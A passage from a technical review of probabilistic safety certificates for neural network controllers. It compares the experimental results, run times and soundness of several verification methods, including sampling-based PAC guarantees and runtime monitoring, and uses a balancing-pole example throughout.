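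The average is the right figure for a machine that starts in a random state drawn the same way as the sample. With 10,000 sampled states, the sampling error is at most about 1.4 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Averaging is less of a problem for upper bounds, because if they average 60 percent, at least one sampled state has a safety probability of 60 percent or less, which may be reason enough to reject the controller.

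As the noise grew, the lower bounds for an infinite horizon approached zero, so in the third stage Zhi and colleagues fixed one large noise level for each system and plotted the bounds against the number of steps. The exponential upper bounds were always tighter than the linear ones. The exponential lower bounds became tighter only after a number of steps, as they had for the pole. Both kinds of bounds again enclosed the simulated frequencies.

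### Tighter bounds from simulation-guided training

Zhi and colleagues also trained certificates with and without the penalty that pulls each bound towards the simulated frequency. With the penalty, the lower bounds for an infinite horizon improved by 47.5 percent on average and the upper bounds by 31.7 percent. The paper's introduction gives 47.5 percent as the maximum improvement instead of the average.

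The paper does not define the percentages either. Suppose that 90 percent of simulated episodes are safe and ordinary training gives a lower bound of 40 percent. If the bound rises by 47.5 percent, it becomes 59 percent. If the gap to the simulated frequency shrinks by 47.5 percent, the bound becomes 64 percent. Both results are a clear improvement but still far below the simulated 90 percent.

The 2-inductive certificates had the opposite effect on the bounds. They were quicker to find but looser, and the formula for the lower bound shows why:

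probability of staying safe for ever ≥ 1 − 2B(s₀) − c

In a 2-inductive certificate, B must not rise on average over two steps, but it may rise by up to c over a single step. The proof bounds the risk at B(s₀) for the even steps and B(s₀) + c for the odd steps, then adds the two bounds. With B(s₀) = 0.1, an ordinary certificate guarantees a 90 percent probability of safety, while a 2-inductive one guarantees at most 80 percent.

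For yes-or-no proofs, 2-induction has no such drawback, because the guarantee is the same whichever certificate provides it.

### What the searches cost

Zhi and colleagues used a workstation with a 32-core processor and one graphics card. The table gives the average time in seconds to train and check a certificate.

| Certificate | Cart-pole | Pendulum | Tora | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety | 1,755 | 1,434 | 623 | 1,022 |
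| Almost-sure safety, 2-inductive | 1,059 | 812 | 416 | 567 |
| Lower bound, infinite horizon | 2,319 | 1,942 | 280 | 587 |
| Lower bound, infinite horizon, 2-inductive | 1,876 | 1,524 | 219 | 314 |
| Upper bound, infinite horizon | 2,892 | 2,283 | 895 | 1,127 |
| Upper bound, infinite horizon, 2-inductive | 2,275 | 1,492 | 651 | 840 |
| Lower bound, T steps, linear | 3,128 | 2,016 | 396 | 776 |
| Lower bound, T steps, exponential | 3,359 | 2,218 | 430 | 825 |
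| Upper bound, T steps, linear | 3,278 | 2,077 | 341 | 894 |
| Upper bound, T steps, exponential | 3,509 | 2,272 | 502 | 1,185 |

2-induction reduced the total time for the infinite-horizon bounds by 25 percent, with individual savings between 19 and 47 percent. It reduced the time for proofs of almost-sure safety by 33 to 45 percent.

For Tora and B1, searching for a lower bound on the probability of safety took less time than searching for an ordinary proof of safety. But a full quantitative analysis needs several certificates. For the cart-pole, the two infinite-horizon bounds and the two linear finite-horizon bounds took more than three hours in total, in addition to the time spent on the failed search for a proof. For Tora, the same four bounds took about half an hour.

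Zhi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by the number of state variables, because the check must cover the whole state space. Their table only partly supports this, since Tora, with four variables, was faster in all ten rows than B1, with two. How hard it is to train a certificate for a particular system seems to matter at least as much.

### A gap between the printed checks and the results

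Some of these results cannot have come from the checks as the technical report prints them. For an infinite-horizon lower bound, the check requires B to fall on average by at least the margin ζ at every safe grid point. This includes the safe grid point where B is lowest, so some possible next state from there must have a value at least ζ lower. The value of B at the grid point nearest to that state differs by less than ζ, so it is also below the lowest safe value. That grid point must therefore be unsafe, in which case B is above 1 at every safe grid point and guarantees nothing. A constant B passes because its margin is zero, but it also guarantees nothing.

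The printed check for 2-inductive proofs of safety has the same defect, because it requires B to fall by ζ at every grid point and for every error. The infinite-horizon upper bounds depend on the condition described earlier that no function can satisfy. The 2-inductive version of these bounds also adds up probabilities in a way that can make the upper bound negative.

The cart-pole controller also violates the theory's assumption that the controller is Lipschitz-continuous. It can only push with a force of +1 or −1, so its output jumps when the push changes direction, and the margin ζ would be infinite.

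UniQQ may well have used different checks from the printed ones, and the simulations are consistent with all its reported results. The ordinary proofs of almost-sure safety are not affected, because their condition lets B rise towards zero where it is negative, which leaves room for a margin. The linear lower bounds for T steps are also sound if the controller is continuous, because their condition lets B rise by c at each step. But the two 2-inductive verdicts and the infinite-horizon bounds need a corrected check before anyone can rely on them as proofs.

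### Disturbing the plant instead of the sensor

Zhi and colleagues give no experimental evidence about wind, friction or other disturbances that act on the plant. Badings and colleagues do in their experiments with logarithmic certificates, where the disturbance enters the plant's equations and the controller reads the true state. Badings and colleagues also use a reach-avoid requirement, which is stricter than safety alone.

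The controllers and certificates each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The researchers made ten attempts with different random seeds for each combination of benchmark and guarantee, and counted the combination as a failure if three or more attempts took longer than 30 minutes. The baseline in the table is their own implementation of an earlier method that uses neither the logarithmic scale nor the improved Lipschitz constants. The times in the table are averages.

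| Benchmark | State variables | Highest guarantee, baseline | Highest guarantee, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none of 90% or more | 99.9999% in 454 s |
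| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% in 400 s |

The logarithmic scale accounts for most of the gain. On the pendulum, the method reached 99.9999 percent in 218 seconds with the logarithmic scale alone, but only 90 percent with the improved Lipschitz constants alone. The planar robot needed both, and even then the method failed at 99.9999 percent.

The improved constants also have to be quick to compute, because a typical benchmark goes through 3 to 10 rounds of checking. Badings and colleagues' method took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a competing program, took 0.5 seconds to produce a first result, which was on average 40 percent larger than theirs, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a constant smaller than theirs.

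Certifying a higher probability took surprisingly little extra time. For the linear system, 99.9999 percent took no longer than 80 percent, and for the pendulum it took less than twice as long. This may mean that the systems were much safer than the lower thresholds required. The disturbances are bounded and the training program adjusts the controller together with the certificate, so some of the final controllers may be safe against every possible disturbance. If so, a yes-or-no proof would have been possible and would have given a stronger guarantee. Badings and colleagues did not run a qualitative verifier, so their results show that high probabilities can be certified, but not that a probabilistic guarantee was needed.

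Three million simulated runs without a failure would also support a figure of 99.9999 percent, with the limits of simulation described earlier.

Badings and colleagues also ran a test that started with controllers from four other training algorithms. Most attempts at 99.9999 percent succeeded, but the result depended on the settings of the certificate training. One pair of settings failed in 5 of the 12 pendulum cases, while another succeeded in all 12 but failed in some cases on other benchmarks. Controllers with more training tended to take slightly longer to verify, perhaps because they had become too specialised in collecting reward.

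### How far each method has got

The number of state variables limits probability certificates more than the controller's size does. Badings and colleagues tried one system with four variables and certified probabilities of up to 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but only 5 of 10 attempts succeeded. Zhi and colleagues report bounds for two four-variable systems, but the doubts about their checks apply to these bounds.

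| Experiments | Kind of answer | Size of state or input | Hidden neurons in controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | yes or no, any running time | 2 to 4 | 200 to 600 | 7 to 29 minutes |
| Zhi and colleagues | probability | 2 to 4 | 200 to 600 | 4 to 58 minutes per bound |
| Badings and colleagues | probability | 2 to 3, and 4 in half of attempts | 384 | 42 seconds to 90 minutes |
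| Sasaki and colleagues (ARCH-COMP) | yes or no, fixed running time | up to 12 | up to 1,000 | seconds to about an hour |

The first two rows give the fair comparison, because the systems, the errors and the computer are the same. The two methods reach the same size of system, and neither is consistently faster. The apparent clear advantage of yes-or-no verification in the last row is on problems that are easier in one important respect. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks have almost no disturbance during the run, whereas Zhi and colleagues' certificates must allow for a new error at every step. The hardware also differs.

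Abate, whose group develops neural certificates, says there is an acute need for methods that scale to complex systems. Even 12 variables would be few for a machine with many joints or a car surrounded by other cars.

Zhi and colleagues, like Badings and colleagues, tested only controllers trained on simulated benchmarks. Neither group tried its method on a physical machine or on a controller already in service. Aircraft taxiing comes closer to a practical application, because Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated probabilities for an experimental Boeing system and Lin and colleagues analyzed the worst case for a taxiing aircraft. But the two taxiing studies used different models and different limits on how far the aircraft may stray, so their results do not show how the two methods would compare on the same controller.

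## When the noise distribution is unknown or changes

Every probability in these experiments depends on a noise distribution that the researchers chose. The engineer of a real machine has to guess or estimate it. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain that methods that assume a distribution can fail when the real one differs, and methods that assume the worst case are often too cautious to be useful.

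When the draughts had a sharp limit, raising it from 0.501 to 0.6 increased the pole's risk of falling within an hour from less than one in a billion to over 94 percent. The risk is just as sensitive when the draughts are Gaussian. The first row of the table gives the assumption, and each other row changes one thing about it.

| Draughts | Probability of a fall within an hour |
|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 0.1 | below 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
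| Standard deviation 0.15 | 0.03 percent |
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 41 percent |
| One draught in 10,000 is a gust with standard deviation 0.5 | 16 percent |
| Each draught is nine tenths of the last one plus a new random part | between 0.03 and 0.35 percent |

An engineer who measures 100 draughts and finds a standard deviation of 0.15 can only conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the true standard deviation is between about 0.13 and 0.17. The risk at 0.17 is 1.3 percent, about 13,000 times the risk at 0.13. With 10,000 draughts the engineer would know the risk to within a factor of three, but only if the distribution is Gaussian.

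The rare gusts are harder to notice. They raise the overall standard deviation only from 0.1 to 0.1001, and a record of 1,000 draughts has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The persistent draughts in the last row still have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a histogram of their strengths would look the same as for independent draughts. But the risk is more than a billion times higher, because successive draughts tend to push the same way.

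### Certifying from recorded disturbances

One approach is to work directly from recorded disturbances instead of assuming a distribution. This gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The ε allows for the chance that future disturbances make the system unsafe, and the δ for the chance that the recorded ones are unrepresentative.

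Wu and colleagues assume that the plant's equations are known and that the disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Their main method has four steps:

1. Record M disturbances d₁, …, d_M.
2. Search for a function h of the state that is zero or less outside the safe set and satisfies h(f(x, dⱼ)) ≥ γh(x) for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.
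3. Accept h if it is positive somewhere in the safe set. The states where it is positive form the certified set.
4. Conclude that a system starting in the certified set stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The signs are the reverse of those in a barrier certificate, since h is positive where the system is safe. If h is positive now, the inequality keeps it positive at the next step, so none of the recorded disturbances can push the system out of the certified set. For a new disturbance to do so with probability at most ε, it is enough that

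M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h, which must enter h linearly. The formula comes from scenario optimization, a theory of decisions based on sampled constraints. In a problem of this kind, at most about m of the recorded disturbances determine the best h, and one could delete the others without changing it. If M is much larger than m, nearly all the records confirm a function that they had no part in choosing, so a new disturbance will probably confirm it too.

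For the pole, we only need to choose R, the half-width of an interval around upright. A recorded draught wⱼ keeps the pole inside the interval if 0.5R + |wⱼ| is at most R, so the smallest suitable R is twice the strongest recorded draught. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 1,582 recorded draughts. If the strongest is 0.45, then R is 0.9, and the pole stays within that tilt for one step with probability at least 99 percent and for five steps with probability at least 95 percent.

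Over an hour, the bound is 0.99³⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Guaranteeing 99 percent for an hour would require 57 million samples, or 66 days of recording at ten per second. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, the FAA's limit for catastrophic conditions, would require 1.8 million years of recording.

The method can also reject a pole that would probably stand for months. If the draughts are uniformly distributed up to 0.51, about 31 of the 1,582 will be stronger than 0.5, which puts R above 1 and leads to rejection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats a rare disturbance like a common one, because h has to withstand every disturbance in the record.

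They therefore offer a second method that requires the condition only on average over the records, plus a margin τ for sampling error. For a model of a jet engine, where the first method certified nothing even at ε = 0.99, the second gave an average upper bound of 48 percent on the risk of leaving the safe set in a single step. With the true distribution the bound was 47 percent, so not knowing the distribution raised it by no more than the margin of 0.01. The second method has no guarantee for several steps, except for simpler classes of system, and its confidence applies to each state separately.

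### What the sampling experiments certified

Wu and colleagues tested ten systems with two to six state variables at 99.9 percent confidence. A worst-case analysis, given the limits of the disturbance, found no safe region in seven of the systems. The first sampling method found none in three.

In one system with two variables, the worst-case region covered 45 percent of the safe set. With ε = 0.01, the sampling method took almost eight minutes to certify 65 percent of the set, and guaranteed a 95 percent chance of staying safe for five steps. With ε = 0.5, it certified 86 percent in under four seconds, but guaranteed only a 50 percent chance of staying safe for one step and a 3 percent chance for five.

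None of the ten systems contains a neural network controller. All have polynomial equations, which the solver requires. The sampling theorem would allow a network, because it requires only continuous dynamics. But each recorded disturbance adds a condition that must hold for every safe state, and a verifier would have to check thousands of these conditions on a system that includes the network.

The sample sizes in these experiments may also be too small, because the count m leaves out some auxiliary polynomials that the solver fits to the records along with h. The later work on infinite horizons, by the same first author, uses a separate set of samples to choose the auxiliary polynomials that interact with the records, and counts one extra coefficient for rescaling them.

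### Safety for ever from a finite record

A bound of (1 − ε)ᵏ tends to zero as the horizon grows. Wu and colleagues avoid this in their infinite-horizon procedure by using samples only to analyze whether the system reaches a robust invariant set. Once inside, the system stays there under any disturbance within the known limits, so that part of the analysis needs no probabilities. They first compute the set from the plant's equations and the disturbance limits. Then they search for a function h that, for every recorded disturbance, grows by at least a factor γ, now above 1, at every step outside the set.

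Since h has a maximum value H, this growth must end, and it can end only in the invariant set. A system that starts with h at β or more reaches that set within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1 steps, so it stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, again with confidence 1 − δ.

The pole with the weak motor is a case where this helps. Its draughts are at most 0.2, and it stays safe forever from any tilt of up to 0.55. Beyond 0.55, its distance from a tilt of 0.75 doubles at each step, ignoring the draught. If c is the strongest recorded draught, h(x) = 0.75 − c − |x| at least doubles at each step for every recorded draught. With two coefficients and ε = 0.03, the formula requires 594 records.

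- If the draughts are concentrated near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the strongest of the 594 will typically be about 0.09. The method then certifies tilts of up to about 0.66. From 0.6, one step is enough, and the pole stays up forever with probability at least 97 percent.
- If the draughts are uniformly distributed up to 0.2, the strongest will be about 0.199. The method then certifies tilts only up to about 0.551, although the pole recovers from 0.65 with probability 93 percent.

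Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the model of two interacting species, where they tried four noise distributions with the same limits. The worst-case regions were identical for all four, but the sampled region was generally larger when the distribution was more concentrated around zero.

The infinite-horizon guarantee can be much stronger than the finite one. In the disc example, the system needs two steps to reach the invariant set from the point (0.45, 0), so the infinite-horizon bound there is 0.97², or 0.9409. With the same ε, the finite-horizon method guarantees less than a 5 percent probability of staying safe for 100 steps. In a system with six variables, the worst-case region covered 6.5 percent of the safe set, while the region with at least a 50 percent chance of staying safe forever covered 72.5 percent.

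Average run times on the nine benchmarks ranged from 23 seconds to 16 minutes. None of the benchmarks has a neural network controller. The procedure also needs the true limits of the disturbance, which no finite record can establish. If gusts on the weak-motor pole can occasionally exceed 0.2, the interval up to 0.55 may no longer be invariant, and the guarantee for all time no longer holds.

### Allowing for every distribution near the estimate

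Distributionally robust verification starts from an estimated distribution and bounds the probability of safety for all distributions within some distance of it. These distributions form the ambiguity set. If the set contains the true distribution with 95 percent confidence, the bound holds with the same confidence.

The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is the average distance by which one has to move the draughts of one distribution to turn it into the other. Suppose the estimated distribution for the pole is uniform between −0.49 and 0.49, so the pole never falls. Moving one draught in 10,000 from 0.49 to 1.49 gives a distribution only 0.0001 away. But a draught of 1.49 knocks the pole over from any tilt it can have, so the risk of a fall within an hour rises from zero to 97 percent.

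Keeping that risk below 4 percent would require a distance of about one millionth. The typical distance between a sample and the true distribution shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reaching that distance would take roughly 90 billion draws, or 300 years of recording.

A reliable limit on the draughts makes the method far more useful. Suppose the estimate is uniform up to 0.51 and no draught can exceed 0.51. With 10,000 records, the typical distance is about 0.003. That is enough to move the 7.7 percent of draughts that push hardest to the right to exactly 0.51, which raises the hourly risk to nearly 2 percent, compared with a bound of 0.019 percent for the uniform distribution. The pole's guarantee could then be no better than about 98 percent, but it would still be informative.

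Wu and colleagues point to a 2024 method by Gracia and colleagues that learns an ambiguity set from samples, divides the states into cells, and computes probabilities for the least favourable distribution in the set. Like other cell-based methods, it becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

### Reusing a certificate after a local change

The plant can change too. For instance, a spill on a warehouse floor alters how a robot moves, but only where the floor is wet. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to keep part of an existing guarantee without training a new certificate or finding out what the change does.

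They start from a certificate like that of Badings and colleagues, which is at most 1 at the initial states and guarantees a probability of at least ρ of reaching the goal safely. Let c be its smallest value in the changed region. By the gambler's argument, the system ever enters that region with probability at most 1/c. If one counts every entry as a failure, the remaining guarantee is

min(ρ, 1 − 1/c)

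provided that c is at least 1. Lutz and colleagues prove that this certificate cannot support a higher guarantee for every possible change, since the system might get stuck in the region for good.

Suppose the pole's weak motor becomes unpredictable at tilts above 0.75. The certificate that guaranteed a 67 percent chance of recovery from a tilt of 0.65 has the value 1/3 at that tilt and at least 2/3 wherever the motor is unpredictable. The pole therefore reaches tilts above 0.75 with probability at most (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, so the guaranteed chance of recovery drops from 67 to 50 percent.

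The experiments of Lutz and colleagues include neural network controllers that steer a simulated robot between nine rooms. In one task, the robot was guaranteed to move from one room to the next with a probability of at least 88 percent. After an unknown change in a third room, the guarantee fell to 70 percent. Across 63 combinations of task and change, training and checking a new certificate took 919 seconds on average, while VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computation.

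For longer journeys, VeRecycle updates the guarantee for each pair of neighbouring rooms and then picks the route whose guarantees have the highest product. In one case the old route had no guarantee left, but a detour had one of about 34 percent. The average guarantee over seven changes was 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for certificates trained from scratch and 42 percent for a slower method that refines the old certificates. When the changed room was next to the destination, VeRecycle gave a guarantee of only 24 percent, compared with 40 percent for refinement, because every route depended on certificates with unnecessarily low values in the changed room.

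This works only if someone knows which states the change affects. A change in the weather affects every state, including the initial ones, where the certificate is at most 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

### What no record contains

All the sampling guarantees assume that future disturbances come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The 1,582 draughts for the pole take less than three minutes to record, so they may all come from one calm spell. Neighbouring draughts are probably also similar, which would leave fewer independent samples than the formula requires. Watson and colleagues' taxiing aircraft had a far higher risk in the dark than in bright light, so a record made only in bright light could miss the higher risk.

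Rare faults may also be missing from the data. If a sensor breaks with probability 10⁻⁵ per step, a record of 1,582 steps has a 98 percent chance of containing no such fault. This does not contradict the guarantee with ε = 0.01, which allows for events a thousand times as frequent. But the guarantee gives no information about what the fault would do. A broken sensor also stays broken, so the errors after the fault are not independent draws.

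Records of past attacks do not solve this problem either, because an attacker who has studied the safeguards based on them can choose an error that no record contains.

The plant's equations may also be unknown. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case using only observed pairs of a state and the next state. With confidence 1 − δ, its method guarantees that for most states the next state is safe with at least a chosen probability. Wu, Wagner and colleagues consider guarantees over longer horizons generally infeasible without further knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply the system responds to small changes.

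"Most" refers to the share of the safe set, not of time. If the guarantee covers 99 percent of the pole's safe tilts, the missing 1 percent could be the tilts between −0.01 and 0.01. With Gaussian draughts of standard deviation 0.1, the pole spends about 7 percent of its time there.

### Monitoring during operation

Wu and colleagues propose a safety monitor that reapplies their one-step guarantee at every step while the system runs. The monitor uses the current state, which is not available to an analysis made in advance. For the weak-motor pole, the probability of recovery is 93 percent at a tilt of 0.65. One step later it may be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, depending on the draught, and the monitor can respond to the new value.

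However, a short-term guarantee weakens when it is repeated over many steps. In the species model, the averaging method of Wu and colleagues certified a one-step safety probability of 0.9573 from one state. If every later state had the same bound, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps would be 1.3 percent. Confidence that every bound holds also falls with repetition, because a bound that is wrong with probability 0.1 percent at each step can be wrong on average once every 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds for the pole.

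A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. If the pole's sensor is accurate, software can calculate each draught from two successive tilts and the action between them, as w = x′ − 2x − u. Suppose the standard deviation of the draughts rises from 0.1 to 0.2. An alarm that goes off when the standard deviation of the last 50 draughts exceeds 0.15 has about a 99 percent chance of detecting the change within five seconds. The pole has about a 0.07 percent chance of falling in those five seconds, compared with 41 percent if it keeps running for an hour.

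The alarm works because the change lasts and a fall usually takes much longer than five seconds. It works less well for the rare gusts, which strike about once every 17 minutes. An alarm could stop the machine at the first draught stronger than 0.5, but about 15 percent of the gusts that exceed 0.5 are already strong enough to knock the pole over. Such an alarm reduces the hourly risk only from 16 to 10 percent.

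Stopping the machine must also be possible. With the weak motor, a pole tilted to 0.95 falls whatever the controller does, so an alarm at that point is useful only if something other than the motor can catch the pole.
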